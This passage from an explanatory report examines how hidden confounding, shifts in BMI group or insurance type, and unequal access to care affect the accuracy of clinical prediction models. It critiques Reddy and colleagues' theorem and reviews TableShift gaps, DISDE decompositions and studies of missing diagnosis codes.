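| 0 (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +4 (new) | 1.2 | −6.8 | −1.3 |

In the new population with an average U of 4, the model predicts about −1.3, but the average outcome is −6.8. In the population where U averages 0, the model's average error is zero, but it still ranks people in the wrong order because its slope is negative.

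One remedy is to give the model the average X of each population as an extra predictor. The average X is always 0.3 times the average U, so it shows how far U has shifted. A linear model with this information learns the slope of +0.45 within populations and predicts −6.8 in the last population, which is exactly right. This works only because every relationship is a straight line that continues beyond the training data, and because nothing except U differs between populations.

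The other remedy is to add proxies for U, though weak proxies remove only part of the error. Reddy and colleagues used proxies that each equal 0.1U plus noise, and found that the model's error fell as they raised the number of proxies from 0 to 20. If the noise variance is 1, adding one proxy changes the prediction in the last population only from −1.3 to −1.5. With 20 proxies, the prediction is −3.5, about half the correct value, and the coefficient of X is still slightly negative (−0.22).

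In versions with curved relationships, Reddy and colleagues found that summary statistics for each population helped a neural network and a decision-tree method, but proxies helped more. Both worked better when the new population's values of U overlapped with those in training.

### The decomposition of predictive information

Reddy and colleagues also offer a general theory based on mutual information. The mutual information of A and B, written I(A; B), is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is zero if A and B are independent. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(A; B | C) is the mutual information of A and B among cases with the same value of C, averaged over C.

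E denotes the population a patient belongs to, φ(X) the features a model computes from the predictors, and Ŷ its prediction. The theory concerns I(Y; Ŷ), the information that the prediction contains about the outcome, and splits it into six terms:

| Term | Symbol | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness | I(φ(X); Y given E) | +1 | How much the features tell about the outcome within each population |
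| Variation | I(φ(X); E given Y) | −½ | How much the features differ between populations among patients with the same outcome |
| Label shift | I(Y; E) | +½ | How much the frequency of the outcome differs between populations |
| Feature shift | I(φ(X); E) | +½ | How much the features differ between populations |
| Concept shift | I(Y; E given φ(X)) | −½ | How much the outcome differs between populations among patients with the same features |
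| Residual | I(φ(X); Y given Ŷ) | −1 | Information about the outcome that the features contain but the prediction has lost |

This decomposition is correct. The prediction's information about Y is the features' information about Y minus the residual. The chain rule for mutual information gives two formulas for the features' information:

I(φ(X); Y) = I(φ(X); Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ(X))

I(φ(X); Y) = I(φ(X); Y | E) + I(φ(X); E) − I(φ(X); E | Y)

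Averaging the two gives the weights of one half. Label shift and feature shift have plus signs because features that reveal the population help predict an outcome that is more common in one population than in another. The total pools all populations, so a high value does not guarantee accuracy in any one of them. It does not guarantee accuracy overall either. Reddy and colleagues point out that a model that gets every yes-or-no answer wrong has the maximum value of 1 bit.

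Their main theorem states that when a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the four middle terms cancel and leave only conditional informativeness minus the residual. They conclude from this that models should learn the relationships specific to each population instead of searching for one that holds everywhere.

### Do the shift terms cancel?

For the case where X causes Y, the proof rests on two inequalities:

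- Variation is at least as large as feature shift.
- Label shift is at least as large as concept shift.

In the causal diagram, the outcome is a collider between the features X and the hidden confounder U, so comparing patients with the same outcome opens a path between the features and the population. Comparing patients with the same features partly blocks a path between the outcome and the population.

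But open and blocked paths show only whether two variables can be dependent, not how strong the dependence is or whether it grows or shrinks. Holding the outcome fixed opens one path, but it also removes some of the existing difference in features between populations, and the second effect can be larger.

The chain rule exposes the problem. If its two formulas are set equal, then

variation − feature shift = concept shift − label shift

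The first inequality requires the left side to be zero or more, and the second requires the right side to be zero or less. Both can hold only if both sides are exactly zero. The inequalities therefore depend on the cancellation, and they fail whenever the terms do not happen to match. When Y causes X, the proof reverses both inequalities, with the same result.

The invented income example satisfies the theorem's conditions, with income as the hidden confounder, obesity as X and hypertension as Y. In the pooled data from its two populations, variation is 0.0059 bits, which is less than the feature shift of 0.0074 bits, so the first inequality is false. Label shift is 0.0042 bits and concept shift is 0.0027 bits. Obesity provides 0.0241 bits of information about hypertension in the pooled data, but only 0.0226 bits within populations. The theorem requires these two figures to be equal.

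The difference is small here but can be larger. In the linear model above, X explains 4.5% of the variance of Y within a population and 10% in the pooled data, where the association has the opposite sign. The simulations that Reddy and colleagues report also conflict with the first inequality, because variation stayed at zero while feature shift rose.

The work appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and at a conference in 2026. The same group's slides for the conference version, *When Shifts Happen* by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, keep both inequalities and the theorem. Abbavaram and Reddy are the same person. A follow-up by the group, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), starts from the same two-term formula.

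Although this proof fails, a shift in a hidden confounder still changes P(Y | X), as the weighted average over Z shows, and a good proxy still reduces the harm. The proof does not establish that the shift terms can be ignored, or that learning separate relationships for each population is always the best strategy.

### Measurements on eight datasets

Reddy and colleagues measured the shifts in eight datasets from TableShift, Gardner and colleagues' collection. In the hypertension dataset, the populations are groups with different BMIs. The first four columns of figures below come from the May 2025 preprint. The last column is the concept shift implied by the chain rule, which equals label shift plus conditional covariate shift minus covariate shift. Conditional covariate shift is the variation term for the raw predictors.

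| Dataset | Label shift | Covariate shift | Conditional covariate shift | Reported concept shift | Implied concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 1.883 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.06 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.107 | 2.032 | 0.08 |
| Public health insurance | 0.412 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 1.945 | 0.42 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.05 |
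| Income | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.10 |
| Unemployment | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 2.010 | 0.02 |
| Online learning | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.25 |

Seven of the eight reported concept shifts are impossible. Every outcome is yes or no, with at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so knowing the population cannot remove 1.883 bits. The error may come from the software package Reddy and colleagues used, which estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points. That works for continuous measurements, but survey answers are mostly categories. The preprint reports very small standard deviations across random subsets of the data, but these show only that the method gives consistent answers.

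The implied figure of 0.24 for hypertension is more believable, but it is only as reliable as the three estimates it is derived from. The label shift of 0.183 is suspiciously large. For example, two BMI groups of equal size would need hypertension rates of roughly 25% and 75% to produce it.

Covariate shift and conditional covariate shift are fairly close in all eight datasets, and the largest difference is 0.053 bits, for hypertension. The two shift terms may therefore nearly cancel in practice, even though the theorem is wrong that they cancel exactly.

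Reddy and colleagues treat the presence of all four shifts as a sign of hidden confounding. The sign is weak, because differences in monitoring equipment and in the definition of the outcome can together produce the same pattern. The hypertension dataset fits the theory particularly poorly. The theory assumes that the population affects the outcome only through the hidden confounder, but the populations in this dataset differ in BMI, and higher BMI directly raises blood pressure. Two otherwise identical people in different BMI groups would have different risks even without a hidden confounder.

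### Accuracy and the choice of variables

Reddy and colleagues then compared five training methods. Two were ordinary training of decision trees (XGBoost) and of a neural network. The other three, Group DRO, IRM and VREX, are designed to withstand shifts. They tested each method with three sets of variables: clear causes of the outcome, a larger set that added plausible causes, and all variables. The table shows average accuracy in new populations, in percent.

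| Method | Clear causes | Clear and plausible causes | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREX | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from adding plausible causes. Adding the remaining variables is the best test of whether non-causal proxies help. It raised accuracy by 0.3 points for XGBoost and 1.9 for IRM, and lowered it slightly for the other three methods. These averages may not include the hypertension data. The preprint's text limits a main comparison of the methods to the six datasets with several training populations, which excludes hypertension, but a caption mentions all eight datasets.

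The ranking of the methods also depends on their settings. After tuning, the neural network averaged 80.9% across five datasets, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. IRM scored 43.5% on diabetes, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs, so unstable training partly explains its low average.

To connect these results to the theory, Reddy and colleagues showed that methods with higher conditional informativeness minus residual were more accurate. This is a weak test because, by the exact decomposition, that difference is a large part of the information in a model's predictions. Accurate models will therefore tend to score well on it whether or not a hidden confounder is present.

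A second measure, sign consistency, is described as the share of cases in which a term moves in the helpful direction when accuracy improves. But the formula in the appendix doesn't include accuracy, and instead counts how often a term moves in the helpful direction when the set of variables grows. XGBoost scores 0.89 for conditional informativeness on this measure, which mainly confirms that more variables usually contain more information.

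### The lists of hidden confounders

The preprint lists possible hidden confounders for each dataset. For hypertension, these are socioeconomic status, access to healthcare, genetic predisposition, stress, the living environment, and diet beyond fruit and vegetables. For intensive care patients with different types of insurance, the lists for a stay of more than three days and for death in hospital both include socioeconomic status, other illnesses, hospital resources and quality of care, and genetic factors. The list for long stays also includes differences in treatment that depend on insurance, and the list for death includes lifestyle.

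GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote these lists. It was given the variables and populations and asked to name hidden confounders that would affect the variables differently across populations. The prompt presupposed that such confounders exist, so the lists are hypotheses, not evidence of confounding.

Several entries are plausible, and independent evidence on income, education and access to care supports some of those for hypertension. Others treat an association as a cause. The intensive care lists include socioeconomic status as an influence on a patient's age, and the hypertension list includes genetic predisposition as an influence on a person's age group. Some entries, such as other illnesses, may not be hidden, since hospitals routinely record them. None of the lists includes a measurement of how much any factor differs between BMI groups or types of insurance, or how much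 it changes a model's predictions.

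## How much accuracy is lost when body mass index group or insurance type changes?

The best-known figures come from TableShift, the collection of prediction tasks from which Reddy and colleagues took their eight datasets. When Gardner and colleagues trained hypertension models on people of normal weight or below and tested them on heavier people, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points. When the insurance type of intensive care patients changed between training and testing, accuracy fell by 6.3 points for predicting death in hospital and 3.4 points for predicting a long stay. A model can lose this much accuracy even when all its probabilities are right.

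### How TableShift works

TableShift contains 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. Seven predict a health outcome, and the rest predict outcomes such as income, voting and loan repayment. The data come mainly from government surveys and hospital records.

For each task, Gardner and colleagues picked one variable, such as BMI category or insurance type, and set aside everyone in certain categories as the new population. They trained models on most of the remaining people, without any information about the new population, and then measured accuracy on unseen people from both populations.

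Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. Nine were ordinary: six neural networks, plus XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. The other ten are designed to withstand shifts. For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that was most accurate on people from the training population. The headline gap for each task is for XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever was more accurate on people from that population.

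### What a fall in accuracy means

Accuracy is the share of people for whom the model's yes-or-no prediction is right. The prediction is normally yes if the predicted risk is above 50%. For patients with a 20% risk, a perfectly calibrated model predicts no and is right 80% of the time. For patients with a 45% risk, it also predicts no but is right only 55% of the time. The risk estimates are correct in both cases, but an outcome with a 45% chance is harder to predict.

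Suppose two hospitals have only these two types of patient, in different proportions:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 20% risk | 80% | 20% |
| Patients with a 45% risk | 20% | 80% |
| Frequency of the outcome | 25% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model | 75% | 60% |

Accuracy is 15 points lower at hospital B, although every predicted probability is correct at both hospitals. Recalibration can't recover those points; only more informative predictors could.

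A useful baseline is the rule "answer no for everyone", whose accuracy is 100% minus the frequency of the outcome. If the outcome is more common in the new population but still below 50%, and a model loses no more accuracy than this rule, the higher frequency may fully explain the model's loss.

A model can also have high accuracy while identifying almost none of the people who have the condition. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network called TabPFN v2 on TableShift's diabetes data. Its accuracy on people from the training population was 87.5%, about the same as predicting that nobody has diabetes. The AUC was 0.82, so it ranked people fairly well, but the other figures imply that it identified only about 2% of those with diabetes. Very few people had a predicted risk above the 50% threshold, and a lower threshold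 would have identified many more of those with diabetes.

### Hypertension in heavier people

The hypertension data come from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention interviews more than 400,000 adults a year. Gardner and colleagues used responses from people aged 50 and over. The predictors cover age, sex, race, state, income, employment and other illnesses such as diabetes. They trained the models on 216,411 underweight and normal-weight people and tested them on everyone who was overweight or obese.

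The outcome is a hypertension diagnosis that people report over the phone. Nobody measured their blood pressure, so people who rarely see a doctor may have hypertension without reporting it. If doctors check heavier people's blood pressure more often, part of the difference between the two groups comes from how often hypertension is diagnosed.

| Method | Accuracy, underweight or normal weight | Accuracy, overweight or obese | Gap in points |
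|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 67.8% | 63.4% | −4.4 |
| CatBoost | 67.0% | 59.9% | −7.1 |
| XGBoost | 67.1% | 58.8% | −8.3 |
| Simple neural network | 66.4% | 58.3% | −8.1 |
| DRO (trains for a worst-case population) | 59.8% | 41.6% | −18.2 |
| "No" for everyone | 59.8% | 41.6% | −18.2 |
| "Yes" for everyone | 40.2% | 58.4% | +18.2 |

The published gap of −4.36 points comes from LightGBM, which lost the least accuracy of the 12 methods that ran on this task. The others lost between 5.9 and 18.2 points. LightGBM's advantage held up in two repeats with different random seeds, which gave 63.6% and 62.8% accuracy in the heavier group. DRO presumably learned to predict no for everyone, since its figures match what that would produce. XGBoost was barely more accurate in the heavier group than predicting yes for everyone.

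This gap probably arose because the models predicted no hypertension for many heavier people whose true risk was above 50%. Weight was not a predictor, so the models could not account for its effect on blood pressure. The higher frequency of hypertension does not explain the gap well, because the rates in the two groups, 40.2% and 58.4%, are about equally far from 50%, which makes neither group much harder to predict.

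For example, people with a certain age and medical history might have a 45% risk at normal weight and a 60% risk if they are obese. The model predicts no for both groups, so it is right for 55% of the normal-weight people and 40% of the obese people. A model with the correct probability would predict yes for the obese people and be right 60% of the time.

This would be a concept shift, which the direct effect of BMI could produce without confounding. Recalibration on heavier people could correct much of the error. But Gardner and colleagues did not report calibration, so the explanation is untested.

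The split is also more extreme than a developer would normally choose, because it removes 68% of the people from the training data. Adding BMI as a predictor would not fully solve the problem, since the model would have to extrapolate to BMI values absent from that data.

### Intensive care patients with different insurance

Both intensive care tasks use MIMIC-III, a database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The benchmark includes 23,944 patients whose first intensive care stay lasted at least 12 hours and less than 10 days. Models predict from the first 24 hours of data. All the patients were at one hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the gaps.

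The patients held out of training as the new population differ by task. For predicting death in hospital, they are all patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, or Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. For predicting length of stay, they are only the Medicare patients, and Medicaid patients are in the training data.

A long stay means more than three days. Gardner and colleagues' summary table gives the threshold as three hours, but this must be a slip. They give it as three days when describing the task, and a three-hour threshold would make every stay long because the data exclude stays under 12 hours.

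The death rate was 8.5% in the training population and 12.4% among Medicare and Medicaid patients. LightGBM's accuracy fell from 94.6% in the first group to 88.3% in the second. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 91.5% and 87.6% accurate, respectively, a fall of 3.9 points. LightGBM's advantage over that rule therefore shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7.

That may be a real deterioration, but the training population's test group had only 890 patients. CatBoost's advantage fell only from 1.9 points to 1.6. Of the 17 methods run on this task, 11 were exactly as accurate as predicting survival for everyone.

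LightGBM's accuracy in predicting long stays fell from 68.9% to 65.5%. The standard error of the gap is 1.5 points, so the true loss could be from about 0.5 to 6.3 points. Long stays were more common among Medicare patients (45.6%, against 39.8%), so predicting no long stay for every patient would have lost 5.8 points.

Neither result isolates the effect of insurance. Medicare patients are mostly older than the rest, so holding them out changes the patients' ages as well as their insurance.

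### Race, admission source and poverty

The diabetes task uses the same telephone survey as the hypertension task, and its outcome is also whether people say a doctor has told them they have the condition. The models were trained on White non-Hispanic people, and the new population was everyone else.

The readmission task covers diabetic patients at 130 US hospitals and other facilities from 1999 to 2008, with emergency room admissions as the new population. Gardner and colleagues describe the outcome as readmission within 30 days, but it was recorded for 42% of patients in training and 49% in the new population. Rates this high suggest that the outcome also includes later readmissions.

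In the childhood lead task, models use survey answers to predict whether a child's blood contains more than 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre. They were trained on children from families with incomes above 1.3 times the poverty line, then tested on children from poorer families.

| Task | New population | Outcome frequency, training and new | Model's gap | Gap for "no" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
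| Hypertension | Overweight or obese | 40.2%, 58.4% | −4.36 | −18.2 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5%, 12.4% | −6.30 | −3.9 |
| Long intensive care stay | Medicare | 39.8%, 45.6% | −3.39 | −5.8 |
| Diabetes | All except White non-Hispanic | 12.7%, 17.4% | −4.48 | −4.7 |
| Readmission | Emergency room admissions | 41.6%, 49.4% | −5.94 | −7.8 |
| High blood lead | Family income up to 1.3 times the poverty line | 2.9%, 8.0% | −5.12 | −5.1 |

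Death in hospital was the only outcome for which the model clearly lost more accuracy than a rule that gives every patient the same answer. In predicting high lead levels in children, all 12 methods had the same accuracy as answering no for every child, both in the training data (97.1%) and among poorer children (92.0%). Accuracy was lower among poorer children only because a larger share of them had high lead levels.

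### Patterns across the 15 tasks

Methods that were more accurate in the training population tended to be more accurate in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. This is partly because some tasks are easier than others in both populations. Unemployment, for example, is so rare that nearly every method scored above 90% in both.

Gardner and colleagues also found that gaps were larger where the frequency of the outcome changed more (correlation 0.71). The non-health tasks account for much of this pattern. In the public health insurance task, coverage was 22% in training and 64% among people with disabilities, and accuracy fell by 14.5 points. Among the health tasks, hypertension had by far the largest change in frequency but one of the smallest gaps. The published measures of this change for diabetes and hypertension appear to be swapped, judging by the frequencies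 in the paper.

No method removed the gaps, and those that narrowed them did so mainly by being less accurate in the training population rather than more accurate in the new one. CatBoost, an ordinary method, averaged 99% of the best accuracy that any method achieved in the new populations. Group DRO averaged 96%, IRM 91% and VREX 88%, although these three require several training populations and so were run on fewer tasks.

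TableShift cannot show how often models fail, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant gap. Where the literature offered no obvious way to split the data, they held out each group in turn and kept the split with the largest gap. For sepsis, they found no gap between two hospitals, so they split the data by time in intensive care instead.

Nor has anyone, including Reddy and colleagues in their reanalysis, shown that confounding causes any of these gaps.

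### Splitting a loss into types of shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky proposed a way to separate covariate shift from concept shift in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Their method, DISDE, compares the model's errors in the two populations on a shared mix of patients, made up of types that are common in both. An invented example with age as the only predictor shows how it works:

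| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the new population | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate in the training population | 20% | 35% |
| Error rate in the new population | 25% | 45% |

The overall error rate is 23% in the training population and 41% in the new one, a loss of 18 points. If p and q are a group's shares of the two populations, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq / (p + q). Here that gives equal weight to younger and older patients. DISDE then goes from 23% to 41% in three steps:

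1. Applying the training population's error rates to the shared mix gives 27.5%. These 4.5 points are covariate shift, because harder patients have become more common.
2. Switching to the new population's error rates, with the same mix, gives 35%. These 7.5 points are concept shift.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new population's own mix gives 41%. These 6 points are covariate shift again, this time from patients who were rare in training.

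With many predictors, no two patients are exactly alike, so the method uses a second model to estimate how likely each patient is to come from each population. The result depends on which predictors are available, and it doesn't identify the cause of a concept shift.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to US census data and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of populations, mostly different states or cities, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of the pairs.

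The share of the accuracy loss due to concept shift varied a lot, even for one outcome. For a model of public health insurance coverage, accuracy fell by 16.5 points between Nebraska and Louisiana, and 62% of this was concept shift. In New York, accuracy fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of this was concept shift.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain these large losses, and for disease they suggest lifestyle and socioeconomic status as possible ones. Their data do not test this explanation for any disease, and pairs with such large losses may not be typical.

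Their results also limit Gardner and colleagues' finding that accuracy in the training population and accuracy in a new population rise together. In an artificial covariate shift from younger to older people, accuracy in the training population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy in the new one. For an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, where the main change was in the relationship between predictors and outcome (concept shift), it explained only 19%. Choosing the model that is most accurate in the training population is therefore less reliable under concept shift.

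Liu and colleagues also measured relative regret, which accounts for some populations being harder to predict. It compares the old model's error rate in the new population with that of the best model trained there. If the old model is wrong for 18% of people and the best new one for 15%, the regret is 18/15 − 1, or 20%. Using the telephone survey behind TableShift's diabetes and hypertension tasks, they trained a model on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest, and the regret was small. This is consistent with the diabetes gap mostly reflecting a higher frequency of diabetes, though TableShift's groups were different.

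Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift explains more of the remaining gaps in TableShift than concept shift does. Their measure of concept shift cannot support this because it compares a neural network's internal values for people in the two populations, and those values depend only on the predictors. If everyone in the new population had twice the risk at the same predictor values, the measure would not change.

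*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an extended version of Liu and colleagues' work last revised in November 2024, covers 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robustness method, much as the choice between LightGBM and XGBoost did for hypertension.

### Newer models

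Since 2023, the main new competitors to decision-tree methods have been tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies the records of past patients with known outcomes and a new patient's data, and the model predicts that patient's outcome without further training.

Cheng and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with six other methods on nine datasets with shifts, including TableShift's diabetes and readmission data. CatBoost had the best average rank (2.0), followed by XGBoost (2.25), while TabPFN v2 averaged 4.25. TabPFN v2 came closer to XGBoost on datasets with mainly covariate shift than on those with mainly concept shift.

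*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, including later versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks. AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. The largest losses were on the childhood lead task, where every model did worse among poorer children. As in TableShift, models that performed better in the training population generally also performed better in the new one.

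The lead models were also worse at ranking the poorer children by risk, which accuracy could not show. Poorer children may simply be more alike in the characteristics that predict lead exposure, so this does not necessarily mean that the models learned something false. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because only about 43 of the 1,476 children in the training population's test group had high lead levels. Repeating the runs with different random seeds, as Loza and colleagues did, does not remove that uncertainty.

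*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) evaluates ways to detect harmful shifts in two of these models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2. Its 14 datasets include one on readmission of diabetic patients, and the changes in accuracy across them range from catastrophic to benign. None of these three studies tested hypertension models across BMI groups or intensive care models across insurance types.

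## How does unequal access to care change the records a model learns from?

A hospital's data contain the diagnoses that doctors recorded, which are not always the diseases that patients have. For hypertension to appear in the data, a patient has to visit a clinic, someone there has to measure the patient's blood pressure, usually on more than one occasion, and a clinician has to recognize hypertension and enter a diagnosis code. The code must then reach the record system that the model's developers use, which may not happen if the clinic belongs to another hospital. Developers usually treat a missing code as the absence of the disease, so a patient missed at any of these four steps counts as free of hypertension. If 80% of the remaining cases got through each step, 41% of all cases would reach the data.

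Predictors go missing from records in the same way. Suppose a model for heart attacks uses diabetes as a predictor. If a patient has diabetes but no recorded diagnosis, the model will underestimate that patient's risk. If many such diagnoses are missing from the training records, the model will also learn too small a difference in risk between people with and without diabetes, because some of the people it counts as non-diabetic have the disease.

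Cost is one reason patients drop out early. The health policy organization KFF, in *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population*, reports that 38.6% of uninsured US adults delayed or went without care or medication in 2024 because of cost, compared with 17.0% of privately insured adults and 18.8% of publicly insured adults. Losses at the later steps are also unequal. According to the review *Bias in medical AI*, poorer patients get fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases and are more likely to use several institutions with separate record systems.

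### Undiagnosed hypertension by insurance status

The NHANES survey measures people's blood pressure and also asks what doctors have told them, so it can detect undiagnosed hypertension. *Characteristics of U.S. Adults With Hypertension Who Are Unaware of Their Hypertension* (Paulose-Ram, Gu and Kit, 2017) reports that in the 2011 to 2014 data, almost 30% of uninsured adults with hypertension did not know they had it, compared with 14.4% of insured adults. Income made little difference. The only significant difference was that people in the highest income group were more often unaware (17.8%) than people just above the poverty line (13.5%), although these figures do not adjust for age.

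Those percentages use the older threshold of 140/90. With the 130/80 threshold, about 41% of US adults with hypertension were unaware of it in 2021–2023.

Uninsured people are more likely to have undiagnosed hypertension, but most people with undiagnosed hypertension have insurance. The overall rate of undiagnosed hypertension in 2011–2014 was 15.9%, which implies that about a fifth of those undiagnosed had no insurance. The pattern for treatment is similar. The American College of Cardiology's summary *NHANES Data* (2026) covers adults whose blood pressure was above the recommended goal in 2021–2023. Of those not taking blood pressure drugs, 89% had insurance and 83% had a regular place for care, compared with 95% and 96% of those taking them.

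Seeing a doctor does not guarantee a diagnosis either. In *Examining the Hypertension Control Cascade in Adults With Uncontrolled Hypertension*, Richardson, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) studied people with a blood pressure of at least 130/80 between 2017 and March 2020. Of those with no healthcare visits in the past year, 75.7% were unaware they had hypertension, as were 51.8% of those with two or more visits. An estimated 36.6 million of the 57.8 million unaware people had seen a health professional at least twice that year. Some of them may not have had hypertension, because the survey took all its readings on one day and guidelines call for readings on separate occasions.

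Clinic records measure the problem more directly than patients' knowledge does, because a model learns from diagnosis codes. *Risk factors of undiagnosed and uncontrolled hypertension in primary care patients* (Adediran, Owens and colleagues, 2024) examined 24,915 patients of the University of Utah's clinics in 2020. All had at least one of the following: high blood pressure readings, a prescription for blood pressure drugs or a hypertension code. Of these patients, 28.6% had no code.

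| Insurance | Patients with hypertension | Share with no diagnosis code | Adjusted odds of having no code, relative to commercial insurance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 12,126 | 34.9% | 1 |
| Medicare | 9,454 | 15.8% | 0.90 (0.81 to 1.00) |
| Medicaid | 2,234 | 42.2% | 1.43 (1.29 to 1.58) |
| None (self-pay) | 908 | 41.9% | 1.32 (1.14 to 1.54) |

The low figure for Medicare mostly reflects age. Only 15.2% of patients aged 65 and over lacked a code, compared with 51.6% of those under 45. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, the difference between Medicare and commercial insurance nearly disappeared, but the higher odds for Medicaid and self-pay patients remained. The study probably understates the effect of poor access, because everyone in it had visited a primary care clinic that year. It also covers a single health system, so clinics elsewhere may miss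 more or fewer cases.

Missing codes can also exaggerate the link between BMI and hypertension. In Adediran and colleagues' data, 40.6% of healthy-weight patients with hypertension had no code for it, compared with about 28% of those with obesity. Doctors may suspect hypertension more readily in heavier patients, or see them more often for other conditions. Suppose that 30% of healthy-weight people and 50% of people with obesity have hypertension. At these rates of missing codes, only 18% and 36% would have it recorded. People with obesity would then appear to have twice the risk of healthy-weight people, when the true ratio is 1.7.

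### Patients who use more than one hospital

Insured patients who see doctors regularly can still have incomplete records, because most US record systems do not capture care that patients receive elsewhere. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (Kar, Bessette and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these gaps affect prediction models for patients aged 65 and over with cardiovascular conditions or risk factors at two hospital networks in Massachusetts. All the patients had Medicare, so the researchers could use insurance claims to find events missing from the networks' records.

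An existing algorithm estimated how complete each patient's record was, from signs such as routine check-ups and repeated visits to the same doctor. Kar and colleagues put the top 20% in one group and everyone else in another. They trained separate models for the two groups to predict events over one year, using 180,950 patients from the first network. They then tested each model on the matching group among 103,061 patients from the second network. The table shows the test results.

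| Outcome and group | Share of events in the network's records | AUC for all known events | AUC for events in the network's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke, less complete records | 28.1% | 0.659 | 0.750 |
| Heart attack or stroke, more complete records | 59.9% | 0.802 | 0.835 |
| Major bleeding, less complete records | 24.1% | 0.567 | 0.662 |
| Major bleeding, more complete records | 55.4% | 0.635 | 0.703 |
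| Death, less complete records | 80.5% | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| Death, more complete records | 88.5% | 0.849 | 0.848 |

For most patients, the network's records contained little more than a quarter of the heart attacks and strokes. A hospital that tested the model on its own records would have found an AUC of 0.750, but the AUC for all known events was 0.659. Part of the higher AUC probably came from distinguishing patients who used the network regularly from those who didn't. Regular users have more diagnoses in their records, and if they have a stroke, the network is more likely to record it.

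Missing outcomes are only part of the problem. The records captured most deaths, and the AUC for death was nearly the same whichever set of events the researchers used, yet it was still 0.106 lower in the group with less complete records. Missing predictors could explain this gap. Because each model was tested only on its own group, differences between the patients may also contribute, and the effect of training on poor records can't be separated from the effect of having poor records at the time of prediction.

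Researchers can use a simulation to separate the effect of missing data from differences between patients by deleting information from records and comparing predictions before and after. Emily Getzen and Qi Long of the University of Pennsylvania describe such a study, published in 2023, in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. They and their colleagues deleted different amounts of data from real records to imitate different levels of access to care. The missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for White patients, including predictions of future hypertension and diabetes diagnoses.

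Getzen and Long stress that related items tend to go missing together. If a record lacks a diabetes diagnosis but includes an insulin prescription, a model can still infer that the patient has diabetes. But a patient who never saw the doctor has neither item in the record. Simulations that delete each item independently leave too many of these clues, so they underestimate the harm. The new method's results still depend on how realistic the deletions are, and the original records already had gaps.

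### Patients who delay care or cannot afford it

Most studies of access to care use a stand-in such as race or insurance. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, instead used survey answers from 134,513 people about whether they had delayed care or had trouble paying for it in the past year. The participants were in All of Us, a US government research programme that links surveys to electronic health records (EHRs). The figures below come from the 2024 preprint, which was published in *Nature Health* in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.

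Of the participants, 42.9% had problems affording care and 34.6% had delayed it. Many were in both groups. The other 46.4% had neither problem, which Zink and colleagues call standard care. The researchers compared the conditions participants reported with the diagnoses in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions (78%), a self-reported condition was missing from the record more often among people with cost-constrained or delayed care than among those with standard care.

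A hypertension diagnosis was missing for 47% of those people and 41% of people with standard care. The 6-point difference is much smaller than the share missing in both groups. All of Us has records only from participating clinics, so many of the missing diagnoses may be in records held elsewhere. Age may explain part of the difference between the groups, because Zink and colleagues did not adjust for it. People with standard care averaged 59 years old, compared with 51 for the cost-constrained group and 47 for the delayed-care group, and in Utah younger patients were much more likely to lack a hypertension code.

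They then trained a model to predict who would receive a first recorded diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. It used two years of earlier records, including diagnoses, laboratory results, age, and the number of procedures and medications.

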